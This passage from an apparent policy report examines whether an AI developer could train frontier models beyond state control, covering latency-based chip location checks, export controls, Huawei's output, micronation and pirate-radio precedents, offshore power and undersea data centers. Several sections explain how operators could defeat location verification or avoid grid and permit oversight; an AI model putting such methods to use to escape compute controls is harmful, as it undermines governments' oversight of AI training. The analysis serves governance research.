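Signals in optical fiber travel at about 200,000 kilometers per second, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is within 1,000 kilometers. The operator can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but cannot make it seem closer.

Nvidia has developed software that lets customers track their own chips this way, but its use is voluntary. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require exported advanced chips to have some form of location verification. Morrison Foerster's list of changes in the November rule includes no such requirement.

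The method would locate a chip at sea only roughly. Suppose a chip on a barge 500 kilometers off Portugal replies over satellite internet to a server in Lisbon in 30 milliseconds. Part of the route is through space, where signals travel at 300,000 kilometers per second, so the chip could be anywhere within 4,500 kilometers of Lisbon. That rules out China but not a warehouse in Madrid. A direct fiber-optic cable to shore would cut the delay to about 5 milliseconds and the radius to 500 kilometers.

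Radar already shows where a satellite is, but not whether the chips are aboard. A chip hidden near a ground station could imitate one on the satellite for a single pass by delaying its replies. It could not do so for an entire orbit, because when the satellite passed over stations on the far side of the world, replies would have to arrive sooner than any signal could travel there from the hidden chip.

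An operator can also defeat the check by disconnecting its chips. The authorities would then know that the chips were missing and who had bought them, but this helps only if the law requires the buyer to account for them. A chip's location also doesn't show who is using it, so a chip that Alibaba rented in Malaysia would pass the check.

### Repairs, software and replacements

A cluster needs a steady supply of parts. Faulty GPUs or GPU memory caused about half of the 419 interruptions in Meta's Llama training run, a failure rate of about 9% of chips per year. At that rate, a cluster of 100,000 chips would have about 25 failures a day, although technicians can fix many of them without a new chip. For a single training run, the operator could bring spares. A run of 10^26 FLOP would have about 720 failures, whether it used 100,000 H100s for 29 days or 10,000 for 290.

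Cutting off software would also take time to have an effect. Nvidia signs the firmware (the built-in software) of its chips, so an operator cannot easily write its own, but the installed version keeps working. The export regulations treat a license key that renews the use of hardware like the hardware itself. BIS could therefore block renewals for chips that need them, but an H100 does not need one for ordinary training.

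The operator's cluster would thus keep working after a cutoff, though it would age. According to the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, developers have kept using older generations of chips for roughly four years to train frontier models. An embargo that began when the chips left port would be far too slow to stop a training run of 29 or even 290 days. But it could keep the operator from getting newer chips and keeping up with the leading companies.

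### Could Chinese chips end the chokepoint?

All of these controls depend on the buyer needing American technology. China is trying to make its own chips, and if it succeeded, a buyer could avoid Nvidia, TSMC and ASML altogether.

It is far from that point in 2026. Feith cites estimates of Huawei's output for the year that range from 62,000 to 160,000 B300-equivalents, about 1% to 2% of the American figure. Feith adds that Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950PR, is still less powerful than Nvidia's H100 from 2022, and that Nvidia's best chips are five to eight times more powerful than Huawei's. An operator using weaker chips needs more of them, along with more power and network equipment, which is a particular drawback on a ship or a satellite.

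China's chipmakers cannot buy ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines, so they use older machines that need more steps and tend to produce more defects. They are also short of high-bandwidth memory. In 2025, Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* found that Huawei's chips were too scattered among developers, and too often defective, for training at the largest scale.

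Huawei's output is much more significant relative to a single cluster. It comes to between 155,000 and 400,000 H100-equivalents this year, at 2.5 H100s per B300, so even the low figure would be enough for a cluster equivalent to 100,000 H100s. China's government could therefore build such a cluster without foreign permission if it was willing to take the chips from its own companies.

The United States has also loosened its own chip controls. A BIS rule of January 2026 allows case-by-case licenses for sales of Nvidia's H200 to China if buyers screen remote users and an outside laboratory tests each shipment. The Institute for Progress (2026) estimates that the rule could permit sales of up to a million chips, with about four times as much computing power as China could produce itself this year. Tan notes that the Chinese government's response had been lukewarm as of May, and it is pressing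 its technology companies to use Chinese chips.

An independent operator at sea would gain little from Chinese-made chips for now. Executives at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek complain publicly that they cannot get enough computing power, so Beijing has little reason to let Huawei sell 100,000 chips to an offshore operator. If China overcame its memory shortage and began exporting chips in large numbers, the operator would need the consent of either the US or the Chinese government, but not both.

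## Micronations and seasteads, and how states ended their claims

An operator with enough chips would still need somewhere to run them. Since the 1960s, several groups have tried to create places outside any state's control. Some founded micronations, self-declared countries that no government recognizes. Others built seasteads, floating or fixed structures meant as permanent homes or businesses. None ran a large computing cluster. HavenCo, a data-hosting company that set up on the North Sea platform of Sealand in 2000, came closest, but it failed. These cases are direct evidence of how governments respond to a claim of independence, but only an analogy for how they would respond to an AI developer.

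### Removal by force

Giorgio Rosa, an Italian engineer, spent several years building a 400-square-meter platform in the Adriatic near Rimini. It stood about 500 meters outside Italy's territorial waters, which then extended six nautical miles. On May 1, 1968, Rosa declared it the Republic of Rose Island, with himself as president, Esperanto as its official language, and its own currency and post office. Italian forces took it over on June 26. The government did not need to argue about statehood, because Rosa was an Italian citizen who had built without a permit from the harbor office. Italy's highest administrative court, the Council of State, rejected Rosa's appeal. Navy divers set off explosives under the platform in February 1969, and a storm sank what was left.

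The Minerva Reefs lie more than 400 kilometers southwest of Tonga's main island, and the sea covers them at high tide. In 1971 a group led by Michael Oliver, a Las Vegas property millionaire, shipped in sand to raise part of the reef. The following January they declared the Republic of Minerva, which was to have no taxes, welfare or economic regulation. Under the law of the sea, a reef that disappears at high tide cannot support a claim to territory, which was a problem for both Oliver and Tonga. Tonga used politics and a show of force to settle the dispute. In June 1972 King Taufa'ahau Tupou IV claimed the reefs by proclamation and sailed out with a convict work party and a brass band to raise the Tongan flag. The neighboring states accepted the claim that September. Another group of Americans landed in 1982, and Tongan troops removed them after about three weeks.

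The most recent and smallest case began in February 2019, when the company Ocean Builders launched a six-meter-wide cabin on a floating steel column between 12 and 15 nautical miles off Phuket. Chad Elwartowski, an American bitcoin investor, and his Thai partner moved in. The cabin was probably outside Thailand's territorial waters, as they claimed, but it was well inside the country's exclusive economic zone, where a commercial structure needs Thailand's permission, and Ocean Builders planned to sell 20 more. In April the Thai navy filed a complaint under a section of the criminal code on acts against the country's sovereignty, which carries a maximum penalty of death. The couple fled before the navy arrived to tow the cabin ashore.

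These three governments took between eight weeks and five months to act after the declaration or launch. A government as slow as Italy's would be too late to stop a 29-day training run on 100,000 H100s, but in time to stop a 290-day run on 10,000. However, none of the three acted with much urgency, and a plant that draws 150 megawatts would take far longer to assemble than a cabin, and more people would see it being assembled.

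### Why Sealand still stands

Sealand is a British anti-aircraft fort from the Second World War, about 12 kilometers off the Suffolk coast. Roy Bates, a former army major, had run an unlicensed radio station from another fort until a court fined him because that fort was within territorial waters. At the end of 1966, Bates and his family occupied the Suffolk fort, which was outside the three-mile limit Britain then applied, and on September 2, 1967, they declared it a principality.

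In 1968 Bates's son Michael fired shots when a boat came to service a navigation buoy nearby. Police charged father and son with firearms offenses the next time they were ashore. A court in Chelmsford dismissed the case that November because the Firearms Act did not apply to conduct outside territorial waters. The judgment concerned only the reach of that statute, but the Bates family has treated it as recognition of Sealand ever since. Parliament could have passed a law covering British subjects on the fort, as it had done for broadcasters the year before.

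Britain extended its territorial waters to 12 nautical miles in October 1987, and the fort has been inside them ever since. Sealand announced a 12-mile limit of its own, which had no legal effect. Britain could evict the occupants under its ordinary law but has not done so, most likely because there is little to gain. The fort has one permanent resident and gets its supplies from England, and the family earns money by selling titles of nobility online. In the 1960s officials considered taking the fort by force but decided against it, since the family might have fought back. To stop anyone from occupying another empty fort, Sunk Head, army engineers blew it up in August 1967.

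### Pirate radio and the ban on supplies

Sealand grew out of offshore radio stations, which are a closer precedent for an offshore AI company because they were businesses with customers on shore. From 1958, broadcasters anchored ships in the North Sea and the Baltic, just outside territorial waters, and played pop music, funded by advertising. Most of the ships flew the flags of countries such as Panama that had no interest in stopping them.

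One Dutch company used a fixed platform instead. REM Island stood on legs 10 kilometers off Noordwijk and began broadcasting radio and television in August 1964. The Dutch parliament passed a law extending Dutch jurisdiction to installations on the seabed off its coast, and police landed on the platform that December. Ships were harder to deal with because boarding one on the high seas would have violated the rights of its flag state.

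The members of the Council of Europe therefore targeted the stations' suppliers. Under an agreement opened for signature in January 1965, each party had to punish anyone under its jurisdiction who ran an offshore station or knowingly helped one. Help included providing or repairing equipment, delivering supplies, carrying people or goods to the ship, making programs and buying advertising. The agreement gave no one the right to board a foreign ship. Britain implemented it through the Marine Broadcasting Offences Act 1967, which took effect that August with penalties of up to two years in prison. Most of the British stations, including Radio London, had closed by then because British companies would no longer be able to advertise with them legally.

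Radio Caroline kept going. It moved its office to Amsterdam and took on supplies from the Netherlands, which had not yet passed a similar law. It stopped in March 1968, when the Dutch company that serviced its two ships towed them away because it had not been paid. Caroline returned in 1972. The Dutch ban came into force in September 1974 and ended Radio Veronica's 14 years of broadcasting, but Caroline moved back toward the English coast and found other suppliers. Its ship sank in 1980, and it returned with another in 1983.

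In August 1985 the British government chartered a ship to sit beside Caroline and a rival, Laser 558, and record every boat that brought them supplies. Laser ran short of money, had trouble with its generators, and gave up within three months, while Caroline carried on. Dutch officials boarded Caroline's ship in August 1989 and took much of the equipment, arguing that the ship no longer had a valid Panamanian registration. The station was back on the air within weeks. It made its last offshore broadcast in November 1990, shortly before a new law allowed British officers to board such ships in international waters. It had been on the air for about 15 of the 23 years since Britain banned it.

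By then governments had also agreed on a stronger rule. Article 109 of the 1982 Law of the Sea Convention allows several states to prosecute unauthorized broadcasting from the high seas: the flag state, the home states of the people involved, any state where the public can receive the broadcasts, and any state whose licensed radio suffers interference. Any of these states may arrest the people and the ship and seize the equipment. The convention came into force in 1994, after the North Sea stations had gone.

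Article 109 would not cover an AI cluster. It defines broadcasting as radio or television transmissions meant for the general public, which excludes training a model and almost certainly excludes answering individual customers over an encrypted link. States would need a new agreement, which could borrow Article 109's idea of giving jurisdiction to every country where people use the service. They could copy the 1965 approach sooner, since each government can forbid its own citizens and companies to work for an offshore developer, supply it or buy from it.

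A ban of that kind would affect a training cluster differently. A radio station needed advertisers every week, while a developer with cash reserves needs no customers until its model is finished. However, a cluster of 100,000 H100s draws about three thousand times the output of a 50-kilowatt transmitter, the kind used on the larger radio ships. Fishing boats could secretly bring Caroline enough diesel at night, but they could not carry enough to power a cluster of that size.

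### Próspera: autonomy granted and withdrawn

Honduras amended its constitution in 2013 to allow special zones, known as ZEDEs, with their own taxes, regulations and courts. The American company Honduras Próspera Inc. organized one of them, Próspera, on the island of Roatán. Próspera describes the zone as a "political and administrative subdivision of Honduras", under Honduran jurisdiction, and never claimed that it was a country. Within it, a company in a regulated industry could choose to follow the rules of one of several dozen foreign countries or propose its own. An AI developer could have asked for the same arrangement. For a company trying to escape regulation, such a zone is more attractive than a platform at sea because it has roads, a port and a legal system that banks recognize.

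The weakness is that the state can change its mind. Honduras Próspera's *Claimants' Memorial on the Merits* (2025), its main filing in a case against the government, relies on a guarantee that the zone's legal framework would last 50 years and on a 2014 decision in which the Supreme Court upheld it. Congress repealed the framework in 2022, after a change of government, and on September 20, 2024, the Supreme Court declared the zones unconstitutional from their origin. In *Will Good Faith Investments Be Protected in Honduras?* (2024), published the same day, Próspera called the path ahead "unclear and perilous" for its 235 registered businesses and more than 1,800 residents, some of them "electronic" residents who need not live there.

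Two years later the zone is still operating. In June, El Mostrador's *Próspera* (2026) described it as tightening its hold on its part of Roatán despite the court's rulings. In September the zone appointed its own "civil prosecutor". Lopez (2026) reports in *PGR no descarta acudir a tribunales por nombramiento de fiscal en ZEDE* that the government's chief lawyer, Dagoberto Aspra, had been considering talks. Days later Aspra confirmed a criminal complaint for treason and usurping public office against two people, including the new appointee, according to Quintero (2026) in *PGR interpone denuncia penal contra ejecutivos de ZEDE Próspera*. Public prosecutors must decide whether to pursue it. Próspera responded by proposing talks with state institutions, according to El Heraldo's *Próspera propone diálogo con instituciones hondureñas tras denuncia de la PGR* (2026). That same week, Cruz (2026)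 still described the special zones as "legally void" in *Investing in Honduras as a Foreigner 2026*.

Honduras Próspera took its case to ICSID, the World Bank's center for investment disputes, in December 2022, under a trade agreement between the United States, Central America and the Dominican Republic. Honduras withdrew from ICSID in 2024, too late to affect the case. A new president, Nasry Asfura, signed the ICSID convention again in March 2026 to attract investors, according to IISD's *Honduras Rejoins ICSID, Deepening Exposure to Multi-Billion Dollar Claims* (2026). Membership took effect on August 16 (Mason, *Honduras Returns to the World Bank's Arbitration Court*, 2026).

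Honduras asked the tribunal to rule on some of its objections to jurisdiction before hearing the rest of the case. The tribunal refused in ICSID's *Procedural Order No 6* (2026) because the objections were too closely tied to the merits, according to Mealey's report *Honduras' Bid To Bifurcate $1.6B Island City Arbitration Denied By Tribunal* (2026). Quintero reports that the tribunal's members planned to inspect the investments on Roatán in October. No award was public as of early December 2026.

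IISD reports that the company is claiming $10.8 billion, more than a quarter of Honduras's yearly economic output, while Mealey's reports $1.6 billion, or roughly 4%. The lower figure may come from the company's more detailed filing of October 2025. Either sum could make a small country hesitate before closing down an American company's project. But the trade agreement lets the tribunal award only money or the return of property, and Honduras may pay instead of returning property, so the investors might not get their autonomy back even if they win.

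### Newer ventures and AI

No seastead or charter city (a new city with its own rules, like Próspera) is publicly known to run a cluster of even 10,000 AI chips. Ocean Builders left Thailand for Panama, where it builds floating homes in coastal waters with the government's consent. Its backers bought a cruise ship, the *Satoshi*, in 2020 but gave up on the project when they could not insure the ship.

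Promoters of "freedom cities" in the United States advertise AI mainly as an industry they would like to attract. Donald Trump proposed up to ten such cities on federal land in 2023, and a lobbying group with ties to Próspera has since sought a law that would exempt them from some federal rules. Frontier Valley, a 2025 proposal, would have put AI and robotics companies on federal land in Alameda, across the bay from San Francisco. The US government would allow developers in such a city to follow lighter rules but would keep its jurisdiction over the land, the company and the chips. Ordinary special economic zones, like the one in Malaysia's Johor state, already host large data centers on similar terms.

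### What decided the outcomes

| Attempt | Distance from shore | What the state did | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| REM Island | 10 km | passed a new law, then sent police | 4 months |
| Rose Island | 11.6 km | seized and demolished it | 8 weeks from the declaration |
| Minerva | more than 400 km | annexed the reefs | 5 months |
| Ocean Builders | about 25 km | filed a criminal complaint, towed it away | under 3 months |
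| Sealand | 12 km | extended its territorial waters | since 1967 |
| Radio Caroline | varied, outside territorial waters | banned supplies, later boarded the ship | 26 years, with breaks |
| Próspera | on land | repealed the law, voided the zone | still operating, without legal status |

Distance from shore explains little about how long these projects lasted. Minerva was by far the most remote and lasted five months, while Sealand, which is within sight of England, has lasted much longer. Being a few miles farther out helped Sealand and Caroline in court until legislatures changed the law. The Dutch parliament took only months to do this for REM Island.

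Recognition mattered more. No government recognized Rose Island, Minerva or Sealand, so none protested on their behalf, and Tonga had its neighbors' approval for acting against Minerva. Próspera's investors can rely on a treaty with the United States, and Honduras has so far responded with legal action rather than force. Caroline lasted because for years at least one country within reach let boats sail out to it, and the supply ban could stop those boats only if every such country enforced it.

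One could object that the survival of some micronations is no evidence about AI, because governments tolerated them as harmless and a large cluster would not be. Sealand fits this explanation well, as does the Principality of Hutt River, a farm in Western Australia whose owner declared independence in 1970 in a dispute over wheat quotas. Australia tolerated it for decades, and the family gave up its claim in 2020, when it owed about three million Australian dollars in tax.

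The other cases fit less well. Rose Island and the cabin off Phuket were about as harmless as Sealand, and the nearest state removed both within months. The claim to be outside their authority provoked Italy and Thailand, and an AI company that made the same claim could expect the same reaction whatever its computers were doing. The radio stations were a nuisance to governments because they used frequencies assigned to others, paid no royalties and ignored the state's control of broadcasting. Yet some lasted for more than a decade, because they had millions of listeners and politicians were slow to take a popular station off the air.

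The objection still mostly holds for a lone platform. Italy blew up a platform that housed a restaurant and a post office, so a government that believed a barge was training a dangerous model would be very unlikely to hold back. The objection is weaker when a country backs the cluster. A country that earned fees from an offshore developer, or wanted to use its models, would have more reason to shelter it than the Netherlands had to shelter Radio Caroline. Governments that objected would then have to put pressure on that country as well as on the ship.

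## Power for offshore and remote data centers

A data center with 100,000 H100s needs about 150 megawatts of continuous power, wherever it is. Most data centers on land buy their electricity from a public grid, though a growing number generate their own. The high seas have no grid, so an operator there would have to generate its own power. This keeps an operator out of a utility's records, but the operator must then get fuel, engines, space and permits from others.

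### What a grid connection gives regulators

Texas has unusually explicit rules for large power users. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6*, passed in 2025, requires anyone who wants more than 75 megawatts at one site to apply to the local utility, show a legal right to the site and pay at least $100,000 for a study. The applicant must also disclose competing requests elsewhere in the state and any backup generators that could carry half of its load. Large users that connect after 2025 need equipment that lets the utility cut them off when the grid runs short of power, which Utility Dive describes as a condition of connection.

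The utility's meter then records how much power the site draws and when. A steady draw of 150 megawatts suggests a large cluster, but it doesn't show what the cluster is training. Texas wrote these rules to protect its grid, and they keep customers' details confidential, so an AI regulator would need a new law to see the data or use the switch.

The US federal government is only starting to survey data centers' energy use. On November 27, the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the US energy statistics agency, proposed an annual survey of data centers of one megawatt or more, according to Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026). The EIA administrator told Senator Elizabeth Warren that the agency's earlier pilot surveys included questions about on-site generation. If the national survey does too, going off-grid will not exempt American operators from reporting.

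Running a data center off the grid avoids the grid-connection application and the shutoff switch. Sites with no grid connection generally fall outside the process run by ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, though the American Public Power Association (2026) notes that they may still have to register with the state. The *Decentralized Access to Technology Alternatives Act of 2026*, a bill introduced in Congress in January, would exempt new, fully isolated power systems from federal electricity regulation. Mondaq's *The DATA Act of 2026 and the Future of Data Center Development* notes that they would still need state and local permits.

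### Gas on land

Developers go off-grid mainly because grid connections take so long. In June 2026 the Texas connection queue was 438 gigawatts, about five times the state's record demand, Utility Dive reported. Thomas's *Bypassing the Grid* lists 59 American data centers that plan about 90 gigawatts of their own generation, mostly from natural gas. Only about 2 gigawatts of that were running in mid-2026, including 1,498 megawatts at xAI's two Colossus sites. A smaller Vantage site in Virginia has run entirely on eight gas turbines since September 2025, according to Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants*. The turbines can produce about 16 megawatts each, nearly enough in total to supply 100,000 H100s.

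Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) estimate in *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* that an off-grid plant costs about $5 billion per gigawatt of computing. At that rate, a 150-megawatt plant would cost about $750 million, a quarter of the price of 100,000 H100s at $30,000 each. Gas turbines are sold out past 2030, so developers are turning to piston engines. Twenty-two manufacturers now have large off-grid orders from data centers, up from 12 a year earlier.

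A private plant also has to handle rapid swings in power demand from AI training. At Colossus 1, the load jumped by 10 to 20 megawatts several times a second, which wears out turbine shafts. xAI installed 150 megawatts of batteries to smooth the load. A public grid absorbs such swings more easily because it has many spinning generators.

The main license is an air permit. US permit rules are based on the nitrogen oxides a plant would emit if it ran all year. At Holbrook and colleagues' illustrative rate of 0.10 grams per kilowatt-hour, a 150-megawatt plant would emit about 145 US tons. That is below the 250 tons that usually trigger a full federal review of this type of plant, but above the 100 tons that require a federal operating permit. In Dallas or Houston, where the air is worse, the stricter review starts at 25 tons.

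These permits can stop a project. Oracle's Project Jupiter in New Mexico applied for permits for two gas plants just under the 250-ton limit, received about 7,155 public comments and withdrew both applications in April. It switched to fuel cells, which emit far less, but in August the state's supreme court suspended the permit proceeding for the fuel cells.

### Solar panels with batteries

*Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026), by the research group Forethought, compares the cost of solar power in orbit with the cost of off-grid power on Earth. For the Earth figure, it prices two systems that each deliver one kilowatt without interruption.

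| Per kilowatt of continuous power | Solar and batteries only | Solar and batteries with gas backup |
|---|---|---|
| Solar panels | 4.6 kW, $5,107 | 3.5 kW, $2,975 |
| Batteries | 80 kWh, $14,000 | 12 kWh, $1,500 |
| Gas turbine, fuel and upkeep | none | $715 |
| Other | $1,200 | $400 |
| Total | $20,307 | $5,590 |
| Cost of electricity over five years | $463 per MWh | $128 per MWh |

Batteries account for about 85% of the gap. A system without gas must store enough energy for several cloudy days in a row, so most of its 80 kilowatt-hours of storage go unused in ordinary weather. A gas turbine that runs a tenth of the time replaces most of that storage. Both prices are high partly because Forethought spreads the whole cost over five years, although solar panels last much longer.

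A system to supply 150 megawatts would cost about $3 billion without gas, as much as the chips, and about $840 million with gas. The system with gas suits a remote desert site with no pipeline, since three or four truckloads of liquefied gas a day, on average, would fuel the turbine.

Training can pause and resume from a saved copy of the model, so an operator that could tolerate interruptions would pay less by going without batteries. At Forethought's price of $1.10 a watt, 150 megawatts of solar panels would cost $165 million and, without batteries, supply about 28% of the energy a cluster could use. If the chips could adjust their power use to the available sunlight, a 29-day training run would take about 104 days.

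Crusoe, a data center developer, and Redwood Materials, a battery recycler, have run a solar-powered data center in Sparks, Nevada, since June 2025. It has 12 megawatts of solar panels and 63 megawatt-hours of used car batteries, with the grid as backup. Crusoe reported that power was available 99.2% of the time over seven months. Forethought's all-solar design for 150 megawatts would need 12,000 megawatt-hours of batteries, about 190 times as much as the Sparks site.

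### Gas at sea, with a worked example

Engineers already know how to generate 150 megawatts on the water. The largest cruise ships have engines totaling close to 100 megawatts, and the Turkish company Karpowership moors floating gas plants, which it calls powerships, at ports that need electricity. For a 250-megawatt contract in Mexico's Yucatán, Karpowership's affiliate Kinetics LNG (2026) planned to add a second vessel that stores liquefied natural gas (LNG) and turns it back into gas.

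Karpowership's Kinetics business and the Japanese shipping line MOL want to put a 20 to 73 megawatt data center on a converted 120-meter ship. WorldPorts' *MOL, Karpowership’s Kinetics join forces on ‘world’s first’ integrated floating data center* describes their agreement as a memorandum of understanding, so it does not commit them to build. According to gCaptain, the target date is 2027 and the possible power sources include grids on land. The ship could therefore sit in a port under the host country's law.

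Holbrook and colleagues cite a contract for 150 million cubic feet of gas a day, enough for about 750 megawatts of piston engines. For 150 megawatts, that gives

150 MW × (150 million cubic feet ÷ 750 MW) = 30 million cubic feet a day

Cooling gas into a liquid shrinks it about 600-fold, to roughly 1,400 cubic meters a day. The time between deliveries depends on the tank:

days between deliveries = tank capacity ÷ daily use

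A standard LNG tanker holds about 174,000 cubic meters, so a storage ship of that size would need refilling every four months. A 7,500-cubic-meter tank would need refilling every five days.

The 29-day training run on 100,000 H100s would use about 41,000 cubic meters of LNG, less than a quarter of a standard tanker's load. The 290-day run on 10,000 H100s would use about the same amount. The operator could load all the fuel for either run before leaving port. At an assumed LNG price of $12 per million British thermal units, the fuel for each run would cost about $11 million, far less than the chips.

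The operator could burn fuel oil in diesel engines instead of using LNG. The engines would burn about 670 tonnes a day, so an ordinary products tanker carrying 45,000 tonnes could supply them for more than two months. Unlike the offshore radio stations, an AI developer that wanted only one training run could do without resupply.

Solar panels could not replace this fuel on a ship. Forethought's all-solar design calls for almost 700 megawatts of panels. At about 200 watts per square meter, they would cover 3.5 square kilometers, the deck area of more than 140 of the largest container ships. On land, the solar farm would cover 7.5 to 15 square kilometers by Forethought's land-use figures, because it also needs space between the rows.

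### Wind, waves and reactors

Norway's Hywind Tampen, an 88-megawatt floating wind farm, has supplied power to offshore oil and gas platforms since 2023, but the platforms still need gas turbines for calm weather. In a good location, a floating turbine averages about half of its rated output, so a computing cluster that draws 150 megawatts would need about twenty of the 15-megawatt turbines now on the market, plus storage or backup. US government researchers put the cost of floating wind at roughly $180 per megawatt-hour in 2023, excluding storage.

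The American company Aikido plans to combine a floating wind platform with a data center, starting with a 100-kilowatt unit in the North Sea, according to ITPro's *Panthalassa has opened the ocean frontier*. A unit that size could power about 65 H100s. The whole North Sea lies inside some country's territorial waters or exclusive economic zone, so Aikido will need that country's permission. An undersea data center near Shanghai draws power from an offshore wind farm.

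Wave power is less mature. The Finnish developer AW-Energy filed for bankruptcy in 2025, and the American company AquaHarmonics closed the same year, according to Latitude Media's *Are Thiel-funded floating data centers enough to make wave energy pencil* (2026). Panthalassa, an Oregon startup, wants to avoid the cost of a cable to shore by using the power on board its steel floats. As each float moves with the waves, it draws seawater up a pipe into a reservoir, and the water drives a turbine, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Floating power plant, AI data center to launch off Washington coast*. Chips on board process users' requests, and the responses are sent by satellite.

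Panthalassa has raised more than $300 million and opened a factory in Vancouver, Washington, in November, according to OPB's *Vancouver gets a factory for floating wave-energy data centers* (2026). Its 52-meter Ocean 3 was undergoing final checks in early December and should enter service next year, according to Haberler's *Panthalassa'nın dalga enerjili yüzen veri merkezi Ocean 3 Pasifik'e açılacak* (2026). The company tested earlier prototypes in 2021 and 2024 but has not yet demonstrated AI computing at sea. If each float delivered one megawatt, which is optimistic for a wave device, a 150-megawatt cluster would need 150 floats.

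A reactor would suit a ship better, because it needs little space and runs for years on one load of fuel. Russia's *Akademik Lomonosov*, a barge with two reactors, has supplied up to 70 megawatts to the Arctic port of Pevek since 2020. Two such barges could nearly power 100,000 H100s, which need about 150 megawatts. On land, Ontario expects to pay 20.9 billion Canadian dollars for four small reactors of 300 megawatts each, or about C$17,400 per kilowatt. At that price, 150 megawatts of capacity would cost C$2.6 billion. An operator would also need a license from a nuclear regulator, which takes years, and fuel from one of the few suppliers, which governments watch closely.

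### Which dependencies give governments a hold

A gas plant on land is the easiest power source to trace. Thomas identified the 59 projects from permits, company filings and satellite images, without government powers. Air permits often list each turbine's model and size. However, these were American projects whose owners had little reason to hide them, and a government sheltering a secret cluster would not publish its permits.

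A pipeline company can also stop deliveries, which would shut down a plant with little stored fuel almost at once. Pressure on an engine maker would take longer to have an effect. Caterpillar's engines need their first major service after about 20,000 hours, or two and a half years of nearly continuous use, so withdrawing technicians would not interrupt even a 290-day run.

The best time to act against a ship-based data center is before the ship leaves port. The ship needs certificates for its engines and fuel tanks from its flag state, which usually delegates the inspections to private classification societies. LNG requires special tanks and a seller with access to an export terminal, while thousands of dealers sell fuel oil. Once the tanks are full, a supplier's refusal to sell more fuel matters only if the operator needs another load. A company that served customers offshore for years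 would need many. Karpowership used such leverage in October 2023, when it cut off electricity to Guinea-Bissau's capital over unpaid bills.

Solar panels and batteries are the hardest power source to cut off, because once they are installed, their maker has no further deliveries to withhold. They are also the hardest to hide, because they cover several square kilometers.

### Avoiding the queue or avoiding the law

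Local opposition to data centers on land is another reason to build them at sea. TechSpot's *The race to build AI data centers at sea faces rough waters* (2026) links interest in floating data centers to disputes over the power and water that land-based ones use. None of the projects below is known to be an attempt to escape AI regulation.

| Project | Own power | Status in late 2026 | Who regulates it |
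|---|---|---|---|
| xAI's Colossus sites | 1,498 MW, gas | operating | Tennessee, Mississippi and US agencies |
| Vantage, Virginia | eight gas turbines | operating, grid connection planned | Virginia and US agencies |
| Crusoe and Redwood, Nevada | 12 MW, solar | operating, grid as backup | Nevada and US agencies |
| MOL and Kinetics ship | 20–73 MW, several options | preliminary agreement | flag state and host port |
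| Aikido, North Sea | 100 kW, wind | planned | the coastal state |
| Panthalassa's Ocean 3 | waves | final checks | United States, and any other flag state |

The clearest case of a company locating its power supply to get more lenient rules is on land. xAI's Colossus 2 data center is in Memphis, Tennessee, a few hundred meters from the Mississippi border, and xAI put its power plant in Mississippi. The state let the company run "temporary" turbines for up to a year without an air permit, a decision now being challenged in federal court. In March 2026, it approved 41 permanent turbines. xAI avoided a Tennessee county's air permit process, but it is still subject to federal law, and Tennessee still has authority over the building that holds the chips.

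Panthalassa comes closest to putting compute beyond national jurisdiction. InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект на воді. У Тихому океані розгорнуть мережу плавучих дата-центрів* (2026) reports that the company plans to deploy its floats in international waters. There they would not need a coastal state's permission or have to wait for a grid connection. But the company and its factory are American, so both remain subject to US law.

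## Training on ships and under the sea, and whether it could be detected

A cluster at sea can sit on the seabed or float on the surface. The evidence about the seabed is better, because companies have run servers there since 2015. In September 2026, Teague and colleagues published a study of whether a government could use undersea data centers to break an international limit on training. Every undersea data center so far has been close to shore and dependent on cables, so a coastal state could control it. The concern is therefore that a state might hide a cluster in its own waters from its treaty partners. A company trying to avoid every state's jurisdiction would more likely use a ship.

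### How an undersea data center works

Builders seal the servers in a steel capsule, often about the size of a shipping container, and a crane barge lowers it to the seabed. Power and fiber-optic cables connect it to shore. In one design, the capsule contains dry nitrogen at normal air pressure, and heat exchangers transfer the servers' heat to the seawater. In the other, the servers sit in an electrically insulating liquid that carries heat to the capsule walls. The liquid also balances the water pressure outside, so the walls don't need to be as strong.

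The main attraction is that cooling takes less power. Microsoft's first test capsule used 3% of its power for cooling, while air-cooled data centers on land have historically used 25% to 40%.

| Site | Period | Equipment | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's Natick, California | August–December 2015 | 1 capsule, about 24 servers | small test |
| Microsoft's Natick, Orkney | 2018–2020 | 1 capsule, 864 servers | 0.24 MW |
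| Highlander, Hainan | commercial since 2023 | 2 capsules, about 800 servers | undisclosed |
| Highlander, Shanghai | since 2026 | 1 module, 192 racks | 2.3 MW |
| Teague and colleagues' hypothetical cluster | none | 75–100 capsules, 100,000 H100s | 150–200 MW |

Microsoft ended Project Natick in 2024 without saying why. *AI's land problem is pushing data centers into the ocean* (Kshetri, 2026) mentions environmental permits and the difficulty of upgrading equipment inside a sealed capsule as likely reasons.

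The Chinese company Highlander is the only one running undersea data centers commercially. It plans to install 100 capsules off the island of Hainan, according to *Data hubs advance digital economy* (Wang and Chen, 2025), but had installed only two by February 2025. Its Shanghai site began operating in May 2026 at 2.3 megawatts, enough for about 1,500 H100s, with a planned expansion to 24 megawatts. *World's First 'Offshore Wind Direct-Linked' Underwater Data Center Goes Online in Shanghai* (Zhang, 2026) puts the total investment at 1.6 billion yuan, including a control center on land. Part of the site is above water and is visible in satellite images, according to *Offshore Data Centre*, a naval analyst's profile.

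The American company DeepGreen has proposed a much larger project. It wants to put 100 megawatts of AI servers in 66 capsules in Alaska's Cook Inlet, powered by up to 350 tidal turbines, according to ChinaTechNews' *Underwater data center proposed for Alaska’s Cook Inlet by East Coast company* (2026). DeepGreen is still applying for federal permits to study the site.

### Could 100,000 H100s train a model on the seabed?

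Teague and colleagues find that power and cooling would be manageable. Undersea power cables already carry more than a gigawatt, several times what the cluster would need. At 2 megawatts per capsule, the cluster would take 75 to 100 capsules and cover 1.7 to 9 hectares of seabed. Nobody has independently confirmed a fully submerged capsule that powerful, but the Shanghai module is close.

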